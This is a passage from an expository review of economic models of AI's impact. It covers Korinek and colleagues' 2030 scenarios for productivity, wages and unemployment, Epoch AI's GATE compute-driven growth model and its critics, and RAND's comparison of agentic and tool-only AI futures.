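The next table shows the effect of raising one input at a time to its value in the extreme scenario. The last column uses the paper's exact formula, without the small effect of new ideas.

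| Inputs | First approximation | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial scenario | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| *d* raised from 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| *m* raised from 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| *a* raised from 0.45 to 0.80 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| All three raised | 0.144 | 0.122 |

Raising the three inputs one at a time adds a total of 0.063 to the first approximation, while raising them all at once adds 0.112 because the inputs are multiplied together. Someone who is moderately more optimistic about every input will therefore be far more optimistic about output.

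The exact figures are lower because the first approximation holds each task's share of spending at its 2024 level. With the model's elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, buyers spend less in total on a task that gets cheaper. Each further cut in its cost then applies to a smaller part of the economy. The exact formula at this elasticity is

*ΔTFP = −2 × ln[1 − 0.6 × m × d × (1 − e^(−a/2))]*

The difference is substantial when gains are large. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work (0.50 × 0.60), and TFP would rise by only 49% even if AI did that work at no cost.

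The elasticity of 0.5 comes from earlier research on tasks and traces back to one estimate across three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues also apply it to AI and human work on the same task, so a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer count as poor substitutes. That is hard to defend if the two reviews are equally good. With an elasticity of 2, the same method would put the extreme scenario's TFP gain at 22% instead of 13%.

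### Which inputs are measurements

All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 values for *m* and *d*. Everything about 2030 is an assumption.

| Input | Latest evidence | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI affects (*m*) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion share (*d*) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task (*a*) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
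| Automation share | 0.50–0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task | About 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Strength of job search outside one's own group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of hiring gap that employers advertise each month | None | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The starting value of 0.14 for *m* measures actual use of AI. It comes from records of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude at work, and includes only tasks with significant use, with tasks where Claude merely assists counted as half. The 2030 values instead span the range of ratings, published in 2024, of what AI could feasibly do. Part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.30 could therefore happen without any better AI, because people begin to use it for work that raters already thought feasible.

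Korinek and colleagues set the starting value of *d* at 10%, which is partly a judgement. In late 2025, US Census surveys found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. They chose a lower figure because firms that use AI apply it to few of their tasks, and only some of the time. For 2030, they assume that adoption will be slower than the recent take-up of language models, since earlier technologies spread much more slowly.

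The values of *a* are based on field trials and results at leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Claude puts *a* at 1.6 on a logarithmic scale, which would mean a fivefold rise in productivity. Even the extreme scenario uses only half that logarithmic value. Usage data also inform the automation share. About half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like delegation, as does about three quarters of its use through software that firms build on it. The extreme value of 0.90 corresponds to a world in which AI agents do most of the work people hand to AI.

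The labour share is uncertain too. The paper uses the conventional 60%, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* puts it at a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. The two figures may use different definitions. With 53%, the worked example gives a TFP gain of 0.029 instead of 0.032, a much smaller difference than any between scenarios.

### The three scenarios in 2030

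At the mid-2026 values, AI does 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4%, of all the work people did in 2024. By 2030 it does 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. The full model turns these shares into the following results.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
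| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
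| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of US workers. In the model, AI directly affects only these jobs.

Growth of 5.4% would exceed the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom. Growth of 15.4% has no precedent. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) describes a path on which AI resembles an industrial revolution, yet growth per person reaches only 4.1%, in 2100.

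The 15.4% is a rate for one year, and nothing in the model would sustain it. Both *m* and *d* follow S-curves. On the extreme curves, AI's share of all work rises from 17% to 30% during 2029, and growth is highest when that share rises fastest. But *m* can't exceed 62.4%, the share of cognitive work, and *d* can't exceed 100%. As AI approaches those limits, growth can come only from further gains per task. The scenario is therefore a steep climb to a higher level of output rather than explosive growth, though the two may look alike in the years to 2030.

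In the extreme scenario, wider use of AI would add more to the TFP gain than more capable AI would. By the exact formula, raising *m* from 0.50 to its ceiling would lift the gain from 13% to 17%. If *m* stayed at 0.50 but people used AI for everything it can do, the gain would rise to 23%. So even if AI capabilities keep improving at the pace of the 2020s or faster, output in 2030 depends heavily on how quickly firms change the way they work.

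### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by about 3% and GDP by about 8%. Most of the difference comes from extra capital, which adds a little over 5 percentage points to GDP, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. Labour still performs the task when a worker uses AI as an assistant, but when AI does the task alone, capital (mainly computing equipment) replaces labour, so firms want much more capital.

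How much capital firms can get depends on how strongly savers and investors respond to a higher return. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital. They halved a published long-run estimate because the economy in that estimate takes decades to adjust. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than this. They assume more because AI's capital is largely computing equipment, which companies finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

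The extreme scenario needs about $66 trillion of additional capital by 2030, at 2025 prices. Anthropic's dollar figures for GDP in the scenarios imply that GDP without AI would be about $33.5 trillion that year. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, or $117 trillion. The extreme scenario adds 56.3% to that, and the substantial scenario adds 13.8%, or $16 trillion. If the $725 billion that the four largest US technology companies planned to spend in 2026 grew 2.5-fold every year, the total by the end of 2029 would be about $18 trillion before wear and tear. That would roughly cover the additional capital in the substantial scenario and a little more than a quarter of that in the extreme one.

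The comparison is rough because other firms and countries also invest, and because the model has only one kind of capital and so can't represent the rapid fall in the price of computing. The comparison still gives a reason to doubt the extreme GDP figure, even if one accepts the assumptions about AI. If capital responds one for one to its rental price instead of three for one, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21.3% above the no-AI path instead of 32.4%. Even the smaller increase would require about $39 trillion of additional capital.

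### How the gain divides between workers and owners

Automation and assistance have the same effect on TFP but different effects on wages. Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a task, then switches to AI that does it for $95. The economy saves $5, but $95 moves from wages to the owners of the equipment. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation because the disruption is large relative to the gain.

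Three effects determine the labour share. In the substantial scenario, they reduce it from 60% to about 56.4%, close to the 56.1% of the exact solution. First, AI does 12% of all work and does three quarters of that alone, so 9% of work moves to capital. For every four tasks that AI takes over, one new task appears for people, so the net loss is 6.75% of labour's income share. Second, the work that remains with people becomes relatively expensive, and buyers spend a larger part of their money on it because they can't easily replace it. This gives about 2% back to labour. Third, scarce capital becomes more expensive, which takes away 1.5%. The total fall is slightly smaller than the fall in the US labour share over the four decades after 1980.

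New tasks matter because they return work to people. According to the research that Korinek and colleagues draw on, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario assumes that this recent pattern continues. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, which goes further than the historical record supports.

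Average pay can rise even if labour's share of income falls. If capital were available in unlimited amounts at an unchanged price, the average wage in the substantial scenario would be 5.6% above the no-AI path. Under the paper's capital supply assumption it is 2.1% above, and if capital responds only one for one it is 1.6% below. In the extreme scenario, the same three cases give +30.1%, +9.7% and −9.2%. Whether AI raises or lowers the average wage therefore depends on how strongly capital supply responds, which nobody has measured for an investment boom of this kind.

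The paper includes a harsher case in which AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but automates 90% of the work it does, creates no new tasks and leaves displaced workers as little chance of switching occupation as in the extreme scenario. Capital also responds only one for one. GDP is then 7.2% above its no-AI level, but total labour income is below its no-AI level by an amount equal to 4.3% of no-AI GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84% of the GDP gain. In the extreme scenario, where GDP rises much more, the same compensation would cost about 9% of GDP, which is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined but only about a third of the gain.

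### Displaced workers and slow wages

People in the other occupations benefit from AI because demand for their work rises as the economy grows. For example, AI might speed up the design and permitting of buildings, but people still have to build them. Output and demand for construction rise, along with builders' wages. Employers in these occupations therefore want more staff while employers of cognitive workers want fewer.

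Cognitive employment falls because of the net loss of tasks, and also because AI helps workers finish tasks faster, so each task needs less labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, about half of the saved labour goes into doing more of the same task and the rest is freed for work elsewhere. In the substantial scenario, this effect is only a tenth as large as that of the net loss of tasks, because AI does most of its work alone.

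Unemployment appears in Korinek and colleagues' month-by-month simulation because people and wages take time to adjust. Wages for cognitive work fall only gradually towards the level at which firms would employ everyone, and in the meantime firms lay people off. These workers look for jobs in both groups of occupations but search less effectively outside their own.

Korinek and colleagues measure that disadvantage from US survey data for 2010–19. Of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job, 19% found it outside the cognitive group, while 11% crossed in the other direction. After adjusting for the groups' different hiring rates, a search outside one's own group is about 17% as effective as one inside it. The substantial and extreme scenarios use lower values, 8% and 4% respectively, partly because unemployed managers and professionals cross over only 10% of the time, against 28% for sales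 and office workers. Crossing is also presumably harder when many people attempt it at once, for jobs that don't exist yet.

The evidence on how fast wages adjust is mixed. Employers reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it for existing staff, which suggests that a large gap would take many years to close. But new hires' pay moves almost one for one with productivity. As a compromise, the paper assumes that half of the gap closes each year, on the grounds that pay becomes more flexible in large, visible and permanent shocks. For example, nominal pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020.

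In the extreme scenario, the assumed speed of wage adjustment determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs. If wages adjust at once, cognitive wages end up 42.2% below the no-AI path and cognitive unemployment is only 2.6%. If only a tenth of the gap to the fully adjusted wage closes each year, cognitive wages end up 2.8% above the no-AI path and cognitive unemployment reaches 24.0%. The headline unemployment figure of 17.9% therefore depends on how fast wages adjust as well as on the amount of automation.

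The model also overstates how well workers do when they switch groups. A displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's wage, with no penalty for lost experience. In the extreme scenario that wage is about 50% higher than the cognitive wage, so a former accountant who becomes an electrician gets a large raise. The paper cites studies of past displacement which find that workers lose 10–20% of their pay when re-employed, with the losses falling mostly on those who change occupation.

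### Estimates from the OECD, banks and universities

The modest scenario reaches a TFP gain of 0.7% by 2030, the same gain that Acemoglu estimates over ten years. By then, AI adds 0.2 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the scenario. Apollo Academy lists an estimate by OECD economists that AI will add 0.2 to 0.5 points a year over 15 to 20 years. The OECD estimate's assumptions include firm-level adoption and a shift of activity between sectors.

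In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI adds 1.3 percentage points to TFP growth in the scenario's last year. They compare this scenario with a 2023 estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs that AI would add roughly 1.5 points to annual labour productivity growth. They put several other estimates in the same group, including those of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Apollo gives much lower figures for these two: 0.1 to 0.2 points a year at the peak for Penn Wharton, with a total gain of 1.5% by 2035, and 0.2 to 0.4 points a year for Aghion and Bunel.

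Apollo's table is a second-hand summary that mixes different measures of productivity, so we can't use it to settle where each estimate belongs. But if its figures are right, both estimates are closer to the modest scenario. The substantial scenario would then be close to Goldman Sachs's projection and well above most of the others, rather than in the middle of the published range.

### Research and robots

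New ideas add almost nothing to AI's effect in the model, because Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI. If AI makes GDP 5% larger, the research budget also grows by 5%, and the growth rate of ideas rises by less than 5%. TFP growth of 1.00% a year would become at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% above the no-AI path by 2030.

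Their reasons are that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, which earlier research has documented, and that physical tasks such as experiments still hold research back. But the result also follows from the equations, in which AI helps research only by making the economy richer and research inputs cheaper. The equations don't include a laboratory whose AI systems do the research themselves.

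New ideas also don't make AI better at automating work in the model. Korinek and colleagues count any self-improvement of AI as part of the assumed gain per task, and they say their innovation effects are probably a lower bound. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would likely require AI that improves itself, but the results provide no evidence that such AI will arrive.

For 2030, omitting AI's effect on general technology probably matters less than omitting its effect on AI itself. If AI doubled the growth of ideas throughout the economy for three years, from 1.67% a year to 3.34%, labour would be about 5% more productive by the end than otherwise. That is far more than the 0.6% in the extreme scenario but much less than the scenario's total gain in output. Faster AI research could matter more because it could directly raise *m* and *a*, which multiply each other.

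The model also leaves out robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030. If robots took over some building or warehouse work, displaced cognitive workers would have fewer jobs to move into, and wages outside cognitive work would rise by less than the model's 33.6%. GDP would probably rise more, since the work that AI can't do would hold back the economy less.

The division between cognitive and other work is coarse. The paper counts healthcare practitioners as cognitive workers, which puts registered nurses in the group that loses jobs. Yet Anthropic lists nursing among the less exposed occupations that displaced coders might enter. The paper also counts teachers as cognitive workers, and it sets the model's ceiling as if AI could eventually do all of their work, including the parts they do in person.

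The model also leaves out total spending in the economy. In a real downturn, people who lose their jobs spend less, which can put others out of work. Without this effect, the model's unemployment figures are too low in the scenarios with the most layoffs. But reviewers of a draft pointed out that the model also doesn't count the boost to demand from building data centres. Axios adds that the model omits political obstacles, such as local opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development. These could slow adoption and investment.

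### The developer's role

According to Axios, two of the five economists behind the model, Korinek and Peter McCrory, work at Anthropic, which sells the kind of AI the model describes. The direction of any bias isn't obvious, because a forecast of rapid growth may help an AI company attract investors, but a forecast that nearly one in five cognitive workers will be unemployed may bring regulation. A more concrete problem is that the starting value of *m* and the evidence for the automation share both come from the use of Claude, whose users may differ from other workers. Korinek and colleagues describe their exposure measure as a proxy and say that, like surveys, it shows AI use is concentrated in cognitive jobs.

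Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, commented on a draft, though Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. In response to their comments, Korinek and colleagues let the return on capital rise and gave the two groups of workers separate wages. Both changes made the outcome for cognitive workers look worse. The paper also prints its equations and every input, so a critic who distrusts the Claude data can replace *m* and recalculate. For example, halving the starting value of *m* to 0.07 changes how fast AI would have to spread to reach the assumed 2030 values, but not the 2030 TFP gain, which is calculated from those values alone.

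## Growth models that link computing investment to automation

Korinek and colleagues assume a level of AI capability for 2030. Another group of models calculates capability from spending on AI, and the extra output from automation then pays for more computing power. This loop can make growth accelerate even if acceleration is not assumed at the outset.

### From Davidson's model to GATE

Davidson built an early model of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2023. In it, AI takes about three years to go from 20% of human jobs to all of them. The model's timing depends heavily on two numbers. One is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic. The other is the "FLOP gap", which is how much less compute AI needs to start having a significant effect on the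 economy. If the gap is small, a modest increase in compute takes the economy from slight to full automation.

Davidson set the growth of AI spending largely by assumption. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), treats spending as a choice made within the model. A "social planner", a fictional decision-maker who knows exactly how AI will develop, runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software to maximise the welfare of a representative household over time, with future welfare discounted by 5% a year. A computer finds the best plan by starting from a guess and adjusting it until welfare stops rising.

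### How investment buys effective compute

The planner can improve hardware efficiency *H*, the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware provides, and software efficiency *S*, which starts at 1 in 2025. Both follow the same rule, where *R* is yearly research spending:

*growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ*

The exponent *λ* is 0.14, so doubling research spending makes efficiency grow about 10% faster. Progress gets harder as efficiency rises, to a degree set by the exponent *φ*, which is 0.32 for software and 0.077 for hardware. To keep growth at a constant rate, the planner has to multiply software research spending by about 5 each time software efficiency doubles, but hardware research spending by only 1.5 each time hardware efficiency doubles.

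Better software speeds up every computer already installed, while better hardware benefits only new purchases. Erdil and colleagues therefore write the change in effective compute *C* as

*dC/dt = C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3C + i × H × S*

Here *i* is the value of new hardware before the extra costs of rapid expansion. The 0.3 is the share of hardware that wears out each year, a rate taken from the Titan supercomputer, whose processors lasted 2.8 years on average.

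Chip factories take about two years to build, so expanding quickly costs more. With *Q* for the existing stock of hardware, measured in operations per year, the planner pays

*cost = Q/(χaH) × [(1 + aiH/Q)^χ − 1]*

where *a* is two years and *χ* is 4. If purchases in a year equal 10% of the existing stock, the planner pays about 1.3 times the normal price. At 50% the planner pays 3.75 times the normal price, and at 100% ten times. With GATE's starting values, $200 billion of spending buys new hardware equal to about 1.3 times the existing stock. Spending $25 trillion, or 125 times as much, would buy only about four times as much hardware.

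### From effective compute to automated tasks

In GATE, the planner can use compute to train a more capable model or to run existing ones. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training. A hundredfold increase in running compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit equivalent to about a 300-fold increase in training compute.

Let *X* be training compute after this adjustment, *T* the amount needed for full automation and *Δ* the FLOP gap in factors of ten. Between 10% automation, where the model starts, and full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do is

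*f = 0.1 + 0.9 × [log₁₀X − (log₁₀T − Δ)]/Δ*

By default, *T* is 10^36.5 operations. The gap, *Δ*, is 55% of the distance in factors of ten between *T* and the largest training run at the start of 2025, or about 5.9. Once automation begins to rise, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do.

The model starts very close to this threshold. With the full 300-fold boost from running compute, a training run of about 10²⁸ operations would cross it, which the model's initial hardware can perform in a year. So the early surge in GATE follows largely from where Erdil and colleagues placed the threshold.

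Automation also depends on how many copies of an AI the planner has enough compute to run. Erdil and colleagues count these copies as "digital workers". A digital worker needs a billion times as much compute for the hardest task as for the easiest. Even after an AI has been trained enough to do the tasks, 10²⁸ operations a year would support about 300 million digital workers on a task halfway up the difficulty scale, but only 10,000 on the hardest one.

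### From automated tasks to output

Output in GATE is

*Y = A × N^(1−α) × K^α*, with *N = (∫ xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)*

Here *K* is ordinary capital and *xᵢ* is the labour on task *i*, counted as people plus digital workers where AI can do the task. The parameter *ρ* sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Its default of −0.65 gives an elasticity of 0.61, a little above the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. General technology, *A*, stays constant. An optional term for land or natural resources has no effect at its default setting.

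| Parameter | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation (*T*) | 10^36.5 | 10³³–10⁴¹ | Comparisons with the human brain and evolution |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance to *T* | 0.55 | 0.4–0.8 | Judgement, from weak evidence |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5–20% | Past spending on computing and research on automation |
| Substitution between tasks (*ρ*) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Estimates for the US economy as a whole |
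| Capital exponent (*α*) | 0.35 | 0.2–0.6 | Capital's share of income |
| Adjustment cost exponent (*χ*) | 4 | 3–5 | Judgement about the chip supply chain |
| Adjustment time (*a*) | 2 years | 1–4 years | Construction times of 635 chip factories |
| Return to research spending (*λ*) | 0.14 | 0.06–1 | Mainly data on a chess program, Stockfish |

These assumptions produce rapid growth in a simplified case where AI labour is unlimited on every task AI can do, people stay in their old tasks and ordinary capital is fixed. At the default values, output is proportional to 1/(1 − *f*), and its growth rate is approximately the yearly rise in *f* divided by (1 − *f*). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, *f* rises by 15 percentage points a year. Growth is then about 21% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks and 30% a year when it can do half. Growth becomes explosive as *f* approaches 1.

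### The default run and its 23% growth in 2027

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call this extremely unlikely to be correct, although both worked on the model. They report growth above 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks, and above 30% when it can do roughly 50–70%. These figures are close to those in the simplified case, but this is partly a coincidence, because the default run also lets workers move between tasks, which raises growth, and limits the supply of digital workers, which lowers it.

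In GATE, as Potlogea and Ho note, "automated" means that AI can do a task, whether or not it actually does. The model has no separate diffusion share, so it doesn't account for the years that firms spend reorganising their work. Its planner uses AI for a task as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost of computing.

In the default run, the world also invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of its output. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and that AI would capture much of this after full automation. Reaching full automation even a year or two sooner is therefore worth so much to the planner that it pays the steep adjustment costs and cuts consumption to do so.

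Nobody invested on that scale in 2025. Potlogea and Ho suggest that companies may expect to capture only part of the benefit, fear future regulation and taxes, or doubt that AI will manage physical work cheaply. They can't identify the main cause, and they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They still treat the gap between modeled and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weak, because an error in the assumed path to full automation would produce the same gap.

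### Adding uncertainty, externalities and labour frictions

Epoch AI built three optional restraints into GATE. The first accounts for externalities, the benefits of research that go to others instead of the company paying for it. In the run that Potlogea and Ho report, the model's planner takes into account only a tenth of the effect of research spending. The second is uncertainty about how far automation can go. The planner assigns a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can reach 100%, and finds out which is correct only by building larger systems. The third is a labour friction so strong that workers never move to another task after AI takes over theirs.

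With all three included, world output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. East Asian economies reached similar rates at their peak in the twentieth century, but the world never has. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The research externality hardly changes investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty to the externality cuts that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still many times what the world actually spent.

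In the simplified case, where workers also stay in their old tasks, 12% growth at 40% automation requires *f* to rise by about seven percentage points a year. At the default FLOP gap, this means effective compute must triple each year. Effective compute has recently grown faster than that, so a result of 12% is unsurprising if one accepts GATE's automation curve. The three restraints reduce investment and keep workers in their old tasks, but they do not change that curve or the assumption that every task can eventually be automated. The 12% figure is therefore fairly robust to slower investment, but it provides little evidence on whether more compute will automate the economy this quickly.

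### Objections and replies

In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of 23% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Output would have to rise by about that much on average across all sectors, including those where people mine ore or clean houses by hand. The two economists doubted that anyone could reorganise the economy in two years, even if AI advanced very fast.

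They also struggled to get a slow outcome from the model. Lowering the FLOP gap from 0.55 to 0.40 delayed the surge only from 2027 to 2028, and with the most pessimistic settings that Benzell could enter, growth still reached 10% in 2030. A tool for comparing scenarios should allow for a future in which AI never transforms growth, and the ranges GATE permits for its settings make that difficult.

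Their main criticism of the equations is that *ρ* gives every pair of tasks the same elasticity. Trimming a hedge and driving a bus are presumably easy to substitute for each other, while washing and cutting hair are complements. Benzell argues that the few indispensable tasks will hold the economy back, however replaceable the rest are, and recommends a much lower *ρ*. The elasticity may also change over time. An AI that handles routine work makes an experienced lawyer more valuable at first, but a better AI might later supervise or replace the lawyer. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that a single constant can't represent this.

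Critics also question GATE's assumption that a single planner decides how much to save and invest. After full automation, nearly all income goes to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. Benzell would let users set the saving rate directly, since governments can also change it by running deficits. Unlike a single planner, rival companies may duplicate each other's training runs or overinvest to win a monopoly. They also don't bear all the harm from accidents or misuse, so even if the world underinvests by GATE's standard, investing faster wouldn't necessarily make people better off.

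Epoch AI replies in the model's documentation that the outputs are conditional and aren't Epoch's own forecasts, and that the general dynamics are more reliable than the numbers. It also warns that some combinations of settings give wrong answers because the computer fails to find the best plan. Potlogea and Ho worry that adding restraints until the results look reasonable would amount to choosing the answer in advance. They also point out that the model's growth is too low because of what it omits, above all improvements in general technology from AI. Erdil and colleagues left these out partly because including them often makes output go to infinity, which the solution method can't handle.

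Potlogea and Ho conclude from these results that explosive growth deserves moderate credence and that confidence in either direction is hard to justify. This is reasonable for the long run. For 2030, GATE mainly shows that growth could become extraordinary well before full automation if firms adopt AI almost as fast as it improves.

### How the difficulty of tasks shapes wages

GATE includes workers but no wages. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses a similar link between computing power and automation to study both output and pay. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and rising computing power automates the simpler ones first. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. Automation lowers pay by pushing workers into fewer remaining tasks, while capital accumulation raises it because the economy produces more of everything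 machines can do, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

Wages can rise forever if some tasks always remain too complex for machines and automation is slow enough. If task complexity has an upper limit, automation eventually reaches it and wages collapse to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Wages can also start falling before then if automation outpaces capital growth.

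GATE's curve has such an upper limit. Each tenfold rise in effective compute automates another 15% of all tasks, so about six rises automate everything. On an alternative curve, each tenfold rise automates 15% of the tasks that remain. If AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, then after two rises it can do 40% on GATE's curve and 35% on the alternative, a gap too small for current measurements to detect. After six rises, it can do 100% on GATE's curve and 66% on the alternative. Data from the first few years of automation will therefore be of little use in predicting whether human work runs out.

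### Physical tasks that resist automation

In *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, Epoch AI concedes that the model treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people in every task, although physical work will probably need robots. Erdil and colleagues chose not to separate physical from cognitive tasks, partly because nobody has good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or the cost of producing robots.

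The production function implies a limit on output when there is a bottleneck of this kind. The table shows that limit, as a multiple of output when people do everything, assuming that people permanently do 40% of tasks, AI labour is unlimited in the other 60%, and ordinary capital is fixed.

| *ρ* | Elasticity between tasks | Displaced workers stay out of work | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
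|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 20 | 36 |
| −0.65 (default) | 0.61 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Growth can no longer become explosive, because the share of tasks left to people never falls below 40%, but output can still rise very fast. A 4.5-fold rise in output means average growth of 16% a year if it takes ten years and about 5% if it takes thirty. At GATE's default elasticity, physical tasks would do more to end the boom than to prevent it. At the lowest elasticity, they would limit output from the start, and most of the gain would come from former office workers doing physical jobs.

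The table probably overstates how easily people could move. It also leaves out new capital, which would raise every ceiling. If capital grew in line with output, the two ceilings at the default elasticity would be about 4 and 10 instead of 2.5 and 4.5.

With robots, the limit on automating physical work would be temporary, but deploying them would take time. Benzell and Fradkin compare this to replacing the world's cars with electric ones, which is still far from complete years after the technology became available. They note that full automation would require replacing much of today's physical capital with equipment that machines can operate. GATE includes adjustment costs for ordinary capital, but it lets AI do physical work without requiring the planner to buy robots first. Its results for 2030 are therefore much less credible for construction, transport and care than for software or office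 work.

### Agent World and Tool World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, compares a future with autonomous AI to one where AI only assists people. In its growth model, researchers produce ideas and ideas raise productivity. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them, so the size of the human population limits growth. In "Agent World", computing power also creates AI agents that work and do research by themselves. Sytsma simulates both worlds from 2025 to 2045 and repeats the simulation with many values for the uncertain inputs.

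Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and 2.6 points at the median. The average is higher because a minority of runs produce extreme growth. In the main findings, Agent World's GDP is about 3.6 times Tool World's by 2045, though Sytsma also gives the ratio as three. If Tool World grew by 2% a year, a steady 3.8-point gap would make Agent World only about twice as large after twenty years, and the median gap would make it 1.7 times as large. The higher ratios probably reflect the same extreme runs, so the median describes a typical result better.

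Agent World usually grows faster than Tool World, which Sytsma acknowledges is unsurprising because Tool World has a human bottleneck by definition. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, because Agent World's agents are inefficient and have too little compute. Agent World's advantage isn't proportional to the number of agents. It reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045 when AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, but partial replacement gives much smaller gains.

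Agent World typically grows by 4–6% a year, far less than GATE's default economy. These rates are averages over twenty years, so we can't infer growth in 2030 from them. Sytsma also assumes that developers solve AI's safety problems and that the transition has no major costs, so the gap between Agent World and a tools-only world is an upper estimate of what a society would give up by banning agents.

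### The parameters that matter most

The compute needed for full automation has by far the widest range of any key input in GATE. The default comes from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, based on the computation done by the human brain and by evolution. The next table applies GATE's automation curve to the range that Epoch AI allows, assuming the effective compute of the largest training run grows tenfold a year from the start of 2025.

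| Compute for full automation | Automation starts to rise | Share of tasks AI can do in January 2030 | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | Late 2025 | 100% | Late 2029 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | Mid-2027 | 50% | 2033 |
| 10⁴¹ | Mid-2029 | 17% | Late 2037 |

Depending on where one parameter falls within its permitted range, AI could therefore be able to do almost all human work by 2030, or the economy could look much as it did in 2025. All three rows assume that compute alone is sufficient for automation. Erdil and colleagues note that training might also run short of data, especially for physical work, and that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ physical operations. Even with the most efficient software GATE's defaults allow, full automation would require a run of about 10³⁰ physical operations.

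The value of automation depends on how easily one task can replace another, which GATE represents with *ρ*. Erdil and colleagues base the default for *ρ* on a review of US estimates of a different quantity, how easily capital replaces labour. Those estimates range from 0.45 to 0.87. When workers can't move, varying *ρ* across GATE's full range changes the ceiling on output from a 10% gain to a twentyfold increase, as the table of physical tasks shows. Better evidence on *ρ* would narrow the projections more than refining the compute equations further.

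Adjustment costs mostly affect timing. With GATE's starting values, raising hardware spending from $200 billion to $1 trillion in one year buys 1.9 times as much new hardware if the exponent *χ* is 3, and 1.6 times as much if it is 5. Without these costs, it would buy five times as much. The difference is about half an order of magnitude, which corresponds to around seven percentage points of automation in the default model. The effect adds up over several years, but each expansion also enlarges the industry, which makes the next one cheaper.

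Sytsma finds a similar ranking using a different method. In the RAND simulations, the inputs that best predict the gap between the two worlds are the number of agents a given amount of compute can run and the share of the economy's investment that goes to compute. Nobody has measured the first input for the economy as a whole, and its value depends on which tasks people count.

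## Models of AI speeding up AI research

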